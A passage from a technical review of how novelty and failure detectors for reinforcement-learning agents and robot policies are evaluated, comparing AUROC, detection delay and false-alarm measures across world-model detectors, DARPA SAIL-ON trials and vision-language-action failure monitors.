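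We would expect an AUROC of 0.51 if the score is 0 until the alarm and 1 from then on. Suppose the alarm comes at step 3 and the onset at step 100. Two of the 99 clean steps score 0, lower than every anomalous step, and the other 97 tie with all of them. AUROC is then (2 + 97/2)/99, or 0.51. A detector that never raises an alarm would get 0.50. AUROC therefore hardly distinguishes a detector that stops every episode at the start from one that does nothing, although an operator would notice the difference at once.

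The same detectors could have looked perfect on detection time if their alarms stayed on and the scorer ignored everything before the onset. Nasvytis and colleagues avoid this problem because they report no detection times for these detectors, but they also report no false alarm rates for them.

The early alarms are partly due to the detectors' settings. Nasvytis and colleagues set the target average run length of these detectors to the average length of an episode. If false alarms occur at a constant rate, an average run length of 200 steps gives a false alarm in 63% of clean 200-step episodes, compared with the 1% target for DEXTER+C and PEDM+C. This explains why false alarms are frequent, but not why they cluster in the first few steps. The detectors test for changes in the mean of Gaussian data, and Nasvytis and colleagues suggest that noisy environments with many state variables may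 be especially difficult for them.

### DEEDEE and the return to AUROC

*DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025), the next paper in this line, returns to reporting AUROC alone. It replaces DEXTER's hundreds of statistics with two: the mean of the last ten values, and a measure of how similar the latest value is to the others. It compares the two detectors on 24 of the tests with correlated noise, and DEEDEE has the higher AUROC in 16 and ties in one.

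The paper's subtitle calls DEEDEE fast, referring to its computation. Training took about 2 seconds, compared with 20 minutes for DEXTER. Aljaafari and colleagues report no detection times or false alarm rates. They mention a CUSUM version, DEEDEE+C, but don't describe or test it.

DEEDEE may well detect correlated noise about as quickly as DEXTER. Both use a ten-step window and isolation forests, and DEXTER+C took between 8 and 28 steps on the correlated-noise tests where DEXTER's AUROC was above 0.80. But AUROC predicts detection speed poorly across different detectors or faults. On Reacher, PEDM+C took 18.1 steps on a correlated-noise test where PEDM's AUROC was 0.87, but missed nearly every severe push, even though PEDM's AUROC for those was 0.98.

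A detection time would be most informative for Reacher when the noise in the arm's state is medium and correlated from one step to the next. DEEDEE's AUROC there was 0.87, compared with 0.51 for DEXTER and 0.55 for PEDM. DEXTER and PEDM also missed almost every fault when Nasvytis and colleagues ran them with CUSUM.

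## World-model agents: counting delay from when the change can be seen

A fault in a walking robot usually shows up within a few steps, but a change in a maze or a video game can stay hidden much longer. A door that no longer opens looks normal until the agent tries it. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* therefore measures delay from the first step at which the novelty is observable. In their conference poster on this work, *Do World Models Already Have Built-In Anomaly Detection?*, Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues describe the task as detecting a novel transition as soon as the agent experiences it, with as few false positives as possible.

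Their agents use DreamerV2, a world model, which is a neural network that learns to predict what the agent will observe next. At each step the model forms a belief about the current state from its memory of earlier steps and the new image. The detector compares this full belief with what the model would believe if it had less information, and raises an alarm when

KL(full ‖ memory only) > KL(full ‖ neither) − KL(full ‖ image only)

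The left side is the model's surprise, or how much the new image changes its prediction from memory. The right side is how much the image helps when the model has no memory. In familiar surroundings, the model predicts the image well from memory, and the surprise stays below this limit.

This rule, the KL bound, has no threshold to tune, so nobody has to guess in advance what a novelty will look like. But it also has only one false alarm rate, so an operator can't accept a longer delay in return for fewer false alarms. Zollicoffer and colleagues compare it with two detectors they tuned for each environment. One is RIQN with CUSUM, from Danesh and Fern's benchmark. The other, PP-MARE, measures the average pixel difference between the image the model predicted and the image it reconstructed after seeing the real one.

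### Two clocks for the same alarms

An episode's delay error is the number of steps between when the novelty first becomes observable and when the detector finds it. Average delay error is the mean over 300 episodes in each novel environment.

In one grid world, the agent has to fetch a key and open a door to reach its goal. If the door is broken, the delay count starts when the agent tries to open it. If there is new lava around the goal, the count starts when the lava comes into view. In a boxing game with a disabled arm, it starts when the agent first tries to use that arm. Only seven of the 41 tests with results count delay from an event like this. The others count it from a fixed step, such as 30, 100 or 300, when the change takes effect.

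If delay were counted from when the door broke, it would mostly measure how long the agent took to reach the door. A detector that always responded as soon as the agent got there would have a delay of 10 steps in an episode where the agent took 10 steps, and 60 steps in one where it took 60.

Measuring delay from when the change becomes visible does not alter the ranking of detectors if none of them raises an alarm before then. They all run on the same policy, so each mean delay falls by the same number of steps. The ranking can change when a detector raises alarms before the change is visible. Suppose a door breaks at step 10 and the agent first tries it at step 50. Detector A raises an alarm at step 53 in every episode. Detector B raises one at step 58 in every episode, and in half of them also raises a false alarm at step 20.

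| Start of the clock and rule for early alarms | Mean for A | Mean for B |
|---|---|---|
| Door breaks, first alarm after that | 43 | 29 |
| Agent tries door, earlier alarms ignored | 3 | 8 |
| Agent tries door, episodes with an earlier alarm dropped | 3 | 8 |
| Agent tries door, absolute error of the first alarm | 3 | 19 |
| Agent tries door, signed error of the first alarm | 3 | −11 |

B looks faster when delay is counted from the break, because its false alarm at step 20 counts as a detection. Counting from the first attempt puts A ahead, unless early alarms count as negative delays. Negative delays also cancel positive ones, so a detector that is 30 steps early half the time and 30 steps late the other half would have a perfect mean delay of 0.

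Unlike the rule that ignores early alarms, absolute error penalises an alarm that is always on. If the novelty becomes visible at step 300, an alarm that fires at random can't get its mean absolute error below about 188 steps, whatever its rate. But the penalty for a false alarm depends on where the experimenter puts the onset. An alarm at step 5 adds an error of 45 steps if the onset is at step 50, and 295 if it is at step 300.

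### Where delay, false positives and AUROC disagree

The KL bound's false positive rate was at most 1% in every unchanged environment. RIQN's was 52% in the grid world, 17% to 43% in four Atari games, and 5% to 68% on four simulated robots. These rates are probably per step, although the paper doesn't give the unit.

The table has at least one test for each of RIQN's CUSUM settings.

| Test | RIQN threshold, drift | RIQN false positives | Delay, KL bound | Delay, RIQN | AUROC, KL bound | AUROC, RIQN |
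|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world, door missing | 10⁻², 10⁻² | 52% | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| CartPole, high damping | 10⁻¹, 10⁻¹ | 68% | 25.0 | 1.7 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Walker, low friction | 10⁻¹, 10⁻¹ | 5% or more | 17.3 | 10.6 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| Walker, high noise | 10⁻¹, 10⁻¹ | 5% or more | 1.5 | 2.1 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Kangaroo, floor swapped | 10⁻², 10⁻² | 39% | 9.9 | 166.3 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
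| Seaquest, growing gravity | 10⁻², 10⁻³ | 43% | 45.8 | 157.3 | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| Boxing, arm disabled | 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁷ | 17% | 52.6 | 347.5 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Freeway, cars frozen | 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁹ | 24% | 0.01 or less | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

On the robots, RIQN had the shorter delay in 12 of 24 tests, the higher AUROC in seven, and the lower false positive rate in none. In seven tests, the detector with the shorter delay had the lower AUROC. In six of these, all with changed friction or damping, RIQN was faster but had an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.70. Zollicoffer and colleagues suggest that these short delays may result from RIQN's high false positive rate.

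The CartPole results support this. RIQN was faster than the KL bound in five of six tests, with delays of 1.7 to 6.2 steps. But an alarm that fires at random on 68% of steps has a mean delay of about half a step, so RIQN was slower than chance in all six. The KL bound took 2.9 to 51.9 steps, while a random alarm firing at the bound's maximum rate of 1% would take 99 on average. As with the monkey, the comparison with chance is less fair to RIQN if its false alarms came in runs.

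On some Atari games, RIQN had both frequent false alarms and long delays. In Seaquest, it raised false alarms on 43% of steps but took 157 steps to detect the growing gravity. Independent random alarms at that rate would have a mean delay of 1.3 steps, so RIQN's alarms must have come in long runs or become rarer after the change. They may have become rarer when the enemies disappeared from the same game. RIQN's AUROC was 0.27 there, so its scores mostly fell after the change, perhaps because a game without enemies is easier to predict.

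The KL bound's own AUROC is also a poor guide to its delay. When the humanoid robot's head became slightly larger, the AUROC was 0.93 and the delay was 44.4 steps. When the four-legged robot's shins became slightly longer, the AUROC was 0.91 and the delay was 1 step. One reason may be that AUROC uses only the surprise on the left side of the rule, while the alarm compares that surprise with a limit that changes at every step.

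A false positive rate reported only as "at most 1%" can also make delays hard to compare. PP-MARE detected low friction on the walker in 2.4 steps, compared with 17.3 for the KL bound, although its AUROC was slightly lower and both had false positive rates of at most 1%. If PP-MARE's true rate was near 1% and the KL bound's was near zero, the two delays are not quite comparable. With high damping on the four-legged robot, the KL bound had an AUROC of 0.51 and a delay of 112.9 steps, about the same as an alarm raised at random on 0.9% of steps.

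Counting delay in steps leaves out computing time. The KL bound ran about 1,340 times as fast as RIQN on the robots and 512 times as fast on the Atari games. If a detector needs longer than one step to compute its score, a machine that keeps moving will travel further before the alarm than it would in the counted steps.

### Did alarms before the novelty count?

The first version of *A Simple Way to Incorporate Novelty Detection in World Models* (2023) averages the absolute delay error, explicitly to penalise both early and late detections. The published version describes average delay error as how many steps off the detection is, but drops the word "absolute". It measures false positives separately, in the unchanged environment.

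The published figures suggest that alarms before the onset did not count toward the absolute error. If they had, an episode's error would be at least the number of alarm steps before the onset, because those steps all fall between the first alarm and the onset. PP-MARE had a false positive rate of 4% in Boxing. In the test where the two boxers suddenly look alike, the onset is at step 300, so an average episode should have about 12 alarm steps before it. The mean absolute error should then be at least 12 steps, but the reported figure is 5.4. For RIQN on Freeway with frozen cars, the minimum would be 24 steps, and the reported figure is 0.5.

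This argument depends on two assumptions: that false positive rates are per step, and that false alarms are as common early in an episode as later. The second could fail for RIQN, because CUSUM can take a long time to reach its threshold. It is safer for PP-MARE, which judges each step separately. Zollicoffer and colleagues even expect PP-MARE's scores to be higher in the first few steps, when the world model has little information. So the scorer probably looked for the first alarm from the onset onwards.

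With absolute errors, RIQN could lose its lead to the KL bound on CartPole with high damping. The change begins at step 30, and if false alarms occurred independently on 68% of steps, the first would come almost at the start of the episode. RIQN's error would then be about 29 steps instead of 1.7, compared with 25 for the KL bound.

The 2023 version notes that RIQN's delay on the lava test does not account for its very high false negative rate there. In the published results, RIQN has the shortest delay on that test, at 0.01 steps or less, compared with 0.11 for the KL bound. If the average still leaves out missed detections, RIQN's lead may come only from the episodes where it detected the lava.

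### Who decides when a change is visible

Zollicoffer and colleagues chose the event from which to count delay for each novelty, and small differences in that choice can matter. A broken door could count as observable on the step when the agent tries it, or one step later, when the image shows it still shut. That one-step difference is larger than the differences between the three detectors' delays on the lava and missing-door tests, which are less than 0.2 steps. Choosing the starting event is even harder for gradual changes. In Seaquest, gravity starts to grow at step 300 and delay is counted from that step, although the first few frames may look almost the same as before.

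A benchmark can also compute the observable onset. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) has people and language models explore small grid worlds and then look for a change in the rules. The paper defines the change time as the first step at which the observations so far would have been impossible under the original rules. It also requires the altered rule to take effect at exactly that step, so the injected and observable onsets coincide.

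This definition removes the judgement but requires the exact rules of the environment, which are rarely known outside a simulator. It also doesn't cover changes in probability. If a door that used to jam one time in ten starts to jam half the time, every observation is still possible under the old rules, so there is no first impossible step.

Warrier and colleagues give a score of 1 for naming the correct step or the one before it, and 0 for any earlier step. Later answers lose credit according to the ratio of the named step to the true one. An answer ten steps late scores 0.71 if the change came at step 10, but 0.99 if it came at step 100, and even an extremely late answer scores about 0.2. Participants can look back through the recorded frames before they answer, so someone who notices the change late can still score 1. The score therefore measures how accurately participants date the change,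 not how quickly they would raise an alarm.

The two approaches can also differ on what counts as new. In the appendix to *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, an agent that has always crossed the grid world from left to right starts on the right and sees the back of the door for the first time. The KL bound flags this as a novelty. Under Warrier and colleagues' definition, it is a false alarm because that view was always possible. But the agent's policy may be unreliable there because it never trained on that view, so an operator might well want the alarm. When Zollicoffer and colleagues trained an agent from both sides, the detector stopped flagging the door and its accuracy improved.

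The observable onset also depends on what the agent does. If it never tries the broken door, the episode has no observable onset and no delay to average. Zollicoffer and colleagues avoid this by using only episodes in which the agent experiences the novelty. A robot that tests its brakes every minute will expose a fault sooner than one that waits for an emergency, but delay measured from the observable onset doesn't include that difference. Measuring from the observable onset is fairer when comparing detectors on the same agent. The time since the brakes failed matters more when judging the agent and its detector together, provided that early false alarms don't count as detections.

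## DARPA's open-world trials: whole episodes as the unit of time

*Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* counts delay in time steps. DARPA, the US military's research agency, counted it in whole episodes in its large SAIL-ON programme (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty). A detector that needed an entire game to notice a change could therefore still have a delay of zero. DARPA (2019) announced the programme because AI systems that master chess and Go adapt badly to changing conditions. The programme ran until 2023.

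*Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) describes DARPA's trials, in which ten teams built agents and six built the tests. The interactive tests used CartPole, Angry Birds, Minecraft, Monopoly and the shooting game ViZDoom. The testers kept many of the novelties secret, because designers who test their own agents already know which changes to expect.

### A trial and its three scores

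A trial is a series of episodes. The first episodes contain no novelty, but then one enters without warning at the start of an episode and stays until the trial ends. The agent may learn during a trial but starts the next one from its original state. In the protocol from *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems* (Pinto, Renz and colleagues, 2022), the agent reports its estimate of the probability that the world has changed after every episode. A probability above the agent's threshold counts as an alarm.

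Three scores measure detection. The first is the share of trials that are correctly detected, meaning that the agent raises an alarm after the novelty enters and none before. The second is the mean number of novel episodes the agent misses before its alarm, calculated over correctly detected trials only. The third is the share of trials with at least one false alarm before the novelty enters.

Suppose a trial has 50 episodes and the novelty enters at episode 13. The agent raises no alarm through episode 14, raises one at 15 and 16, raises none at 17, and raises one in every episode after that. The trial is correctly detected, with two missed episodes (13 and 14). If a second trial has a stray alarm at episode 4 and a third has no alarm, one third of the trials are correctly detected and one third have a false alarm. The mean number of missed episodes is still 2, because it is taken only over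 correctly detected trials.

The count of 2 follows Pinto and colleagues, who stop counting at the first correct alarm. The formula in DARPA SAIL-ON's *Program Metrics*, written for the programme's image, handwriting and video tasks, counts every novel episode without an alarm, so it adds episode 17 and gives 3. *NovPhy*, the Angry Birds testbed, also gives 3 because it includes the episode in which the alarm comes, which makes its lowest possible delay 1.

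### One early alarm voids the trial

Pinto and colleagues argue that an agent has no information about how many clean episodes remain when it raises a false alarm, so a false alarm is equally bad wherever it falls. They therefore record whether a trial has any false alarms, not how many. One advantage of this approach is that an agent that always reports novelty and one that never does both have zero correctly detected trials. Balanced accuracy, which averages the shares of clean and novel episodes that the agent judges correctly, gives both agents 0.5.

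They also state that their measures don't depend on the number of clean episodes. That is true of the formulas, which weigh every trial equally, but not of the score that a fallible detector can expect. Suppose a detector raises a false alarm in each clean episode with probability a and detects the novelty in each novel episode with probability d, all independently. With k clean episodes and m novel ones,

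P(correctly detected) = (1 − a)ᵏ × (1 − (1 − d)ᵐ)

The first factor shrinks with every clean episode. The table applies it to five published set-ups, assuming every length in the stated range is equally likely. The second row is from *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (2023), which tests the HYDRA agent.

| Test | Clean episodes before the novelty | Trials without an early alarm, a = 1% | Trials without an early alarm, a = 2% |
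|---|---|---|---|
| Angry Birds, human players | 1–4 | 98% | 95% |
| CartPole++, HYDRA | 7 | 93% | 87% |
| Polycraft | 5–20 | 88% | 78% |
| Angry Birds, programs | 1–40 | 82% | 68% |
| CartPole3D | 20–40 | 74% | 55% |

Both Angry Birds rows come from *NovPhy*, where people correctly detected the novelty in 90% to 100% of trials, depending on its kind, and no program exceeded 65%. People were probably much better at the task, since they usually noticed the novelty in the first level that had it. But at a false alarm rate of 2%, their shorter clean run alone would raise the share of correct trials by 27 percentage points.

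The rule favours cautious detectors. Suppose a fast detector raises a false alarm in 2% of clean episodes and detects the novelty in 80% of novel ones, while a cautious detector does so in 0.1% and 20%. The fast one misses an average of 0.25 novel episodes before detecting the novelty and the cautious one misses 4, so the fast one has the shorter mean delay however long the clean run was. But with 40 novel episodes after 5 clean ones, the fast detector gets 90% of trials right and the cautious one 99%. With 40 novel episodes after 40 clean ones, the figures are 45% and 96%.

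The share of correctly detected trials gives no credit for speed, because an alarm in the last episode counts as much as one in the first. An agent could do well just by counting episodes. In Polycraft, the novelty always arrives by episode 21, so an agent that always raised its alarm then would get every trial with a novelty right, with no early alarms. The main sign of a problem would be that it missed 7.5 novel episodes on average. The programme relied partly on trust to prevent this. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025), which describes the Monopoly tests, notes that teams were expected not to exploit such cues deliberately.

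A detection rate alone also doesn't show why a detector failed. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports that a Monopoly agent, tested in trials of 100 games, detected 32% to 90% of novelties, depending on the group, and equalled or beat its best competitor in all nine groups. In one group, that competitor detected only 3%. It may have raised alarms too rarely or too early, but readers can't tell which because the results table lists only detection and win rates.

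### A fast detector and a cautious one in CartPole3D

*Weibull-Open-World (WOW) Multi-Type Novelty Detection in CartPole3D* (Boult, Windesheim and colleagues, 2022) compares two detectors on a version of CartPole in which balls fly around the cart. Each trial had 200 episodes of up to 200 steps. Both detectors check 64 quantities, such as speeds and prediction errors, and accumulate evidence across episodes. One fits a Weibull distribution to the most extreme values seen in episodes without novelty, while the other assumes the values follow a Gaussian.

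The first Gaussian version raised an early alarm in every trial. Boult and colleagues then made it ignore anything within three standard deviations of the mean, which gave the results below.

| Novelty and detector | Correctly detected | Early alarm | Missed episodes, as printed | Missed episodes, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different balls, Weibull | 100% | 0% | 3.76 | 3.76 |
| Different balls, Gaussian | 72% | 28% | 2.67 | 3.69 |
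| Different ball movements, Weibull | 100% | 0% | 8.57 | 8.57 |
| Different ball movements, Gaussian | 77% | 23% | 4.91 | 6.41 |

In the printed results, the Gaussian detector is clearly faster and the Weibull detector clearly more reliable, but the delays seem to count each voided trial as zero missed episodes. Every detection rate in the detailed results is a multiple of 1/30, which suggests 30 trials per setting. The delays are also multiples of 1/30, and most of them could not be averages over only the 20 to 25 trials that the Gaussian detector got right. The last column divides the total missed episodes by the number of correctly detected trials, as the programme's definition requires.

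The Gaussian detector's lead then almost disappears for different balls. For different movements, it remains only because of the setting labelled easy, where the Weibull detector missed 15.27 episodes. A timer that always declared novelty at episode 41 would have missed about 10. In the hard setting, the Weibull detector was faster, with a delay of 4.03 episodes against the Gaussian detector's 6.29. The cart failed more often in the hard setting, which may have helped detection because both detectors raise their estimate after repeated failures.

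Counting failures as zero also distorts the results for novelties that the Weibull detector rarely detected. When the balls interacted in a new way, it detected the novelty in one of 30 trials at medium difficulty, with a reported delay of 5.10 episodes. If that figure is an average over all 30 trials, with the 29 failures counted as zero, the single detection came after 153 missed episodes. The programme's formula avoids such zeros by leaving the delay undefined when there are no correct detections.

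The Gaussian detector's early alarms correspond to a false alarm rate of about 1% per clean episode, if the rate was constant. At that rate, about 95% of its trials would have been free of early alarms with 5 clean episodes, and 37% with 100. Its large deficit against the Weibull detector is therefore partly due to the choice of 20 to 40 clean episodes.

### More detections and more voided trials

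Goel and Lymperopoulos ran several versions of an agent in Polycraft, a variant of Minecraft in which the agent must build a pogo stick. They tested 288 novelties, each in three trials of 50 episodes. The basic version detects novelty through explicit rules about objects and the effects of actions. A second version adds a learned model of how the other characters behave, and a third reports only what it detects in images.

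| Detector | Correctly detected | Early alarm | Missed episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 83.3% | 3.2% | 0.69 |
| Rules and behaviour model | 86.1% | 6.1% | 0.58 |
| Images only | 56.6% | 34.1% | 3.44 |

The image detector's share of correctly detected trials was 27 points lower than the rules', entirely because it raised more early alarms. Among trials without an early alarm, both detected the novelty in 86%. The image detector was also slower.

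The behaviour model helped where characters acted differently. For new actions, it raised correct detections from 61.1% to 74.1% and cut missed episodes from 3.76 to 1.23, but early alarms rose from 0% to 7.4%. For new objects, the rules already raised the alarm in the first novel episode of every correctly detected trial, so the behaviour model could add little. It increased early alarms from 1.6% to 8.7% and reduced correct detections from 95.9% to 88.9%.

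Goel and Lymperopoulos found false alarms in 3 of 150 clean episodes with the behaviour model, and noted that a 2% to 3% chance of a false alarm per episode adds up to a much larger chance over a whole trial. This is correct, but the per-episode rate was probably lower. At 2%, about 22% of the trials would have had an early alarm, but only 6.1% did, which suggests a rate of about 0.5%. Three false alarms are too few for a good estimate, and clustering could also explain part of the difference.

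A detector that seldom detects anything can also score well on delay. In *NovPhy*, two Angry Birds programs look for a change in how often they pass a level. Datalab chooses among six strategies, while Pig Shooter always shoots at the pigs, so its results change little when something new appears. Pig Shooter had fewer correct detections than Datalab for all eight kinds of novelty, but a shorter delay for seven of them. When the novelty affected the environment as a whole, Pig Shooter's mean delay was 2.5 levels and Datalab's was 4.75. Pig Shooter's mean was calculated from only about two detections, or 1% of 200 trials, compared with 44% for Datalab.

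### What happens inside an episode

In CartPole3D, an alarm on any of the 200 steps of the first novel episode counts as zero missed episodes, and an alarm one step later, in the second episode, counts as one. A detector that takes 190 steps therefore ties with one that takes 2, and beats one that takes 210 by a full episode.

The pole may also fall long before the episode's report is due. An alarm raised after the fall still gets a delay of zero, so the score doesn't show whether the warning came in time to prevent the failure. Unlike Danesh and Fern's benchmark, a SAIL-ON trial can include faults that end an episode quickly, because the agent gets another episode.

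The Polycraft results show how little we can learn about this from the episode count. When traders appeared in new places or other relations between things changed, the rule-based agent correctly detected the novelty in 96.3% of trials and missed no episodes in those trials, yet it built the pogo stick in only 48.4% of novel episodes. It may have noticed the change too late in each episode or had no way to respond. When other characters took new actions, it detected the novelty in only 61.1% of trials but still succeeded in 94.4% of novel episodes. One of the programme's lessons, according to Holder and colleagues, is that an agent's performance after a novelty does not depend directly on detecting it accurately.

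Counting episodes makes more sense when a change is visible only in the results of whole games, as it is for programs that monitor their pass rate. It also suits an agent that can lose a few games without serious harm while it adapts, but not a robot that breaks something on its first novel run.

*Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) describes a plan to use both kinds of score for simulated missions. The detection measures are the share of correctly detected trials and the number of instances needed for detection. Each mission also scores 0 for failure, 1 for success and 0.5 if the agent recognises a novelty and aborts. An alarm at the end of a failed mission would still count as immediate detection under the first two measures, but the agent earns the 0.5 only if it recognises the novelty early enough to abort.

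## Robot failure detectors: one verdict per episode

DARPA's trials ran many episodes in a row and counted how many went by before the agent reported a change. Researchers who build failure detectors for robot arms treat each episode, such as one attempt to fold a towel, as a complete test. If the robot is failing, the detector should raise an alarm during the attempt. Neural networks trained to imitate human demonstrations control the robots. Many of these networks are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements.

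Failures take too many forms to collect in advance, so many detectors learn only from successful episodes and raise an alarm when something looks different. They work as novelty detectors, but researchers score them on whether the robot failed.

### From a stream of scores to one verdict

The detector scores every step, and a single alarm marks the whole episode as a failure. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) gives the usual definitions. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of failed episodes with an alarm at any step. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of successful episodes with no alarm, which equals 1 minus the per-episode false alarm rate. When successes and failures are unequal in number, researchers report balanced accuracy, the average of TPR and TNR.

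In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) compute per-episode AUROC the usual way, from each episode's highest score. One of their two detectors keeps a running total of non-negative scores, so its highest score is the final total. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) smooths the scores over 50 steps before taking the maximum, so a single spike counts for less.

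Balanced accuracy can rise even as most alarms become false. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) reports a detector's results on 2,772 episodes, of which 135 were failures. The detector's AUROC was 0.977 per episode and 0.908 per camera frame. At a high threshold, it caught 80% of failures and raised false alarms in 2.0% of successes, for a balanced accuracy of 89%. A lower threshold caught 96% of failures, with false alarms in 6.1% of successes, and balanced accuracy rose to 95%. But false alarms rose from about 53 to 161, more than the roughly 130 correct alarms at that threshold.

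Detection time is the step of the first alarm in a failed episode, often given as a share of the maximum length. It is counted from the start of the episode because nobody injected a failure at a known step. An alarm at step 1 therefore gets the best possible detection time, even if the robot works normally until it drops a cup at step 200. If a failed episode raises no alarm, Gu and colleagues set its detection time to the full length, while *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) leaves it out.

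### A threshold that varies with time

Scores often rise during difficult parts of a task, such as a grasp, even when the robot succeeds. A constant threshold has to be above these peaks, which makes it too high for the rest of the episode. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a conformal band, a threshold that changes over the episode to follow the usual scores of successful episodes.

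They use some of the successful episodes to compute the mean score μ at each step t and a spread σ, which can be larger at steps where successes vary more. For each remaining successful episode, they find the largest deviation from the mean, in units of the spread. *Foresight* (2026) writes this as

R = maximum over t of (score at t − μ at t) / (σ at t)

(Xu and colleagues print the difference the other way round, which would measure falls in the score.) The threshold is then

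threshold at t = μ at t + h × (σ at t)

where h is a single number, chosen so that only a small share α of the R values exceed it.

Suppose there are 99 values of R, α is 5%, and h is the 95th smallest value, so four values lie above it. A new successful episode crosses the threshold at some step exactly when its own R exceeds h. If the new episode is exchangeable with the other 99, its R is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, and it exceeds h only if it ranks among the five largest. The chance of a false alarm anywhere in the episode is therefore 5%, however strongly its steps depend on one another.

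Xu and colleagues aimed for a false alarm rate of 5% but had only 12 to 23 values of R in their tests on real robots. With 12 values, even setting h to the largest gives a rate of 7.7%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses a quantile without the correction for small samples, so it treats its false alarm level as approximate.

Exchangeability fails when the robot's tasks or surroundings change. When Gu and colleagues set bands on familiar tasks and tested them on new ones, the TNR fell below the guaranteed level on three of five benchmarks. Xu and colleagues found that bands set under normal conditions sometimes flagged nearly every success when a real robot was given a crumpled towel or a towel of a new colour. Calibrating the bands on successes from the changed conditions avoids this problem, but requires collecting those successes first.

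The detector itself can also break the assumption. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, set a threshold that should have flagged 10% of planning steps. It flagged 15.6% when the robot planned on a fixed schedule, and 33.3% when high scores made the robot plan more often. The extra planning steps came when scores were high.

Even when exchangeability holds, the band limits only false alarms. Römer and colleagues state that their guarantee covers the recognition of successes, not of failures, so a detector that never raises an alarm would satisfy it. The detection rate and the delay depend on how failures change the score, which can't be learned from successes alone. *Foresight* chooses α to maximise balanced accuracy, which requires labelled failures, so α no longer reflects an operator's choice of false alarm rate.

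### Accurate detectors that raise the alarm late

Xu and colleagues tested nine detectors on four simulated tasks, both with the camera in its normal place and with it bumped upwards during the episode. With their main policy, each task had 1,000 test episodes in the normal setting and 2,000 in the bumped-camera setting. The best balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots, where each test had only 20 to 50 episodes.

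One of these detectors, STAC, adds up the disagreement between the robot's successive plans and compares the total with a constant threshold. In all eight simulated settings, its average alarm came after the average successful attempt had finished. Summing probably causes this delay, because the total must exceed the totals of successful episodes to trigger an alarm, and those are highest at the end.

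A time-varying band made STAC's alarms earlier in all eight settings but less accurate in three. When two arms had to pass a hammer while the camera was bumped out of position, the mean detection time fell from 638 to 241 steps, and weighted accuracy fell from 0.72 to 0.46. Weighted accuracy is a questionable measure, though, because Xu and colleagues multiply TPR by the share of successes and TNR by the share of failures. An alarm that was always on would therefore score 0.63 or 0.76 in this setting, depending on the policy.

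Römer and colleagues propose a score that falls with detection time, measured as a share of the maximum episode length:

timestep-wise accuracy = (TPR × (1 − mean detection time) + TNR) / 2

A detector that is always right but waits until the last step gets 0.5, the same as one that never raises an alarm.

The FIPER paper compares seven detectors on three simulated and two real tasks. It uses 50 successful episodes per simulated task and 10 per real task to train the detectors and set their thresholds. FIPER raises an alarm only when two scores, ACE and RND-OE, are both high. ACE measures the policy's uncertainty about its next actions, and RND-OE measures how unfamiliar its observations are.

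| Task and detector | Balanced accuracy | Detection time | Timestep-wise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a rope, FIPER | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| Folding a rope, ACE | 0.82 | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block, STAC | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block, ACE | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Average of five tasks, FIPER | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Average of five tasks, ACE | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
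| Average of five tasks, RND-OE | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.59 |

On average, accuracy among the three detectors increases with detection time. With the rope, ACE's earlier alarms more than make up for its slightly lower accuracy. With the T-shaped block, STAC gets the higher timestep-wise accuracy even though it raises alarms later than ACE and is no more accurate. The formula implies that STAC caught only about half of the failures and ACE nearly all, but that STAC raised far fewer false alarms. The time penalty applies only to correct alarms, so it lowers a detector's score less if the detector catches fewer failures.

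Per-episode AUROC can hide even larger differences. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) compared two detectors that read a VLA's internal activity. Their AUROCs were nearly equal, at 0.991 and 0.988. But the first detector caught 99% of failures, a median of 10 steps after the failure began, and raised false alarms in 3% of successes. The second caught 95%, after a median of 25 steps, with false alarms in 6% of successes.

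Measuring these delays requires an onset time for each failure, which Ahmed and colleagues define by rule. A failure begins when the robot drops the object for the last time, or when it misses a stage that a set share of successful attempts had reached by then, whichever is earlier. With another VLA, they used this rule to count alarms that came before the onset and so could not be responses to the failure. On two groups of tasks, these early alarms made up 29% to 38% of one detector's alarms and at most 21% of the other's.

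Gu and colleagues instead had people mark when they would have taken over from the robot. That moment is hard to judge when a robot freezes or keeps missing a grasp, because it may still recover. With one VLA, their detector flagged 40% of the failures right after the first step. The robot has done almost nothing at that point, so the detector may have been responding to a task or starting position that usually leads to failure.

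### When failures last longer than successes

Many simulators stop an episode as soon as the robot completes the task and otherwise let it run to the time limit. Failed episodes are therefore longer, which helps any detector whose maximum or total score grows with time. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, successes took a median of 13 planning steps and failures 28. If every episode had one of these two lengths and the scores were pure noise, the highest of the 41 scores from one success and one failure would fall in the failure with probability 28/41. A detector with no skill would then have a per-episode AUROC of 0.68 when episodes are scored by their maximum. If the scores were positive and the detector added them up, the AUROC would be close to 1.

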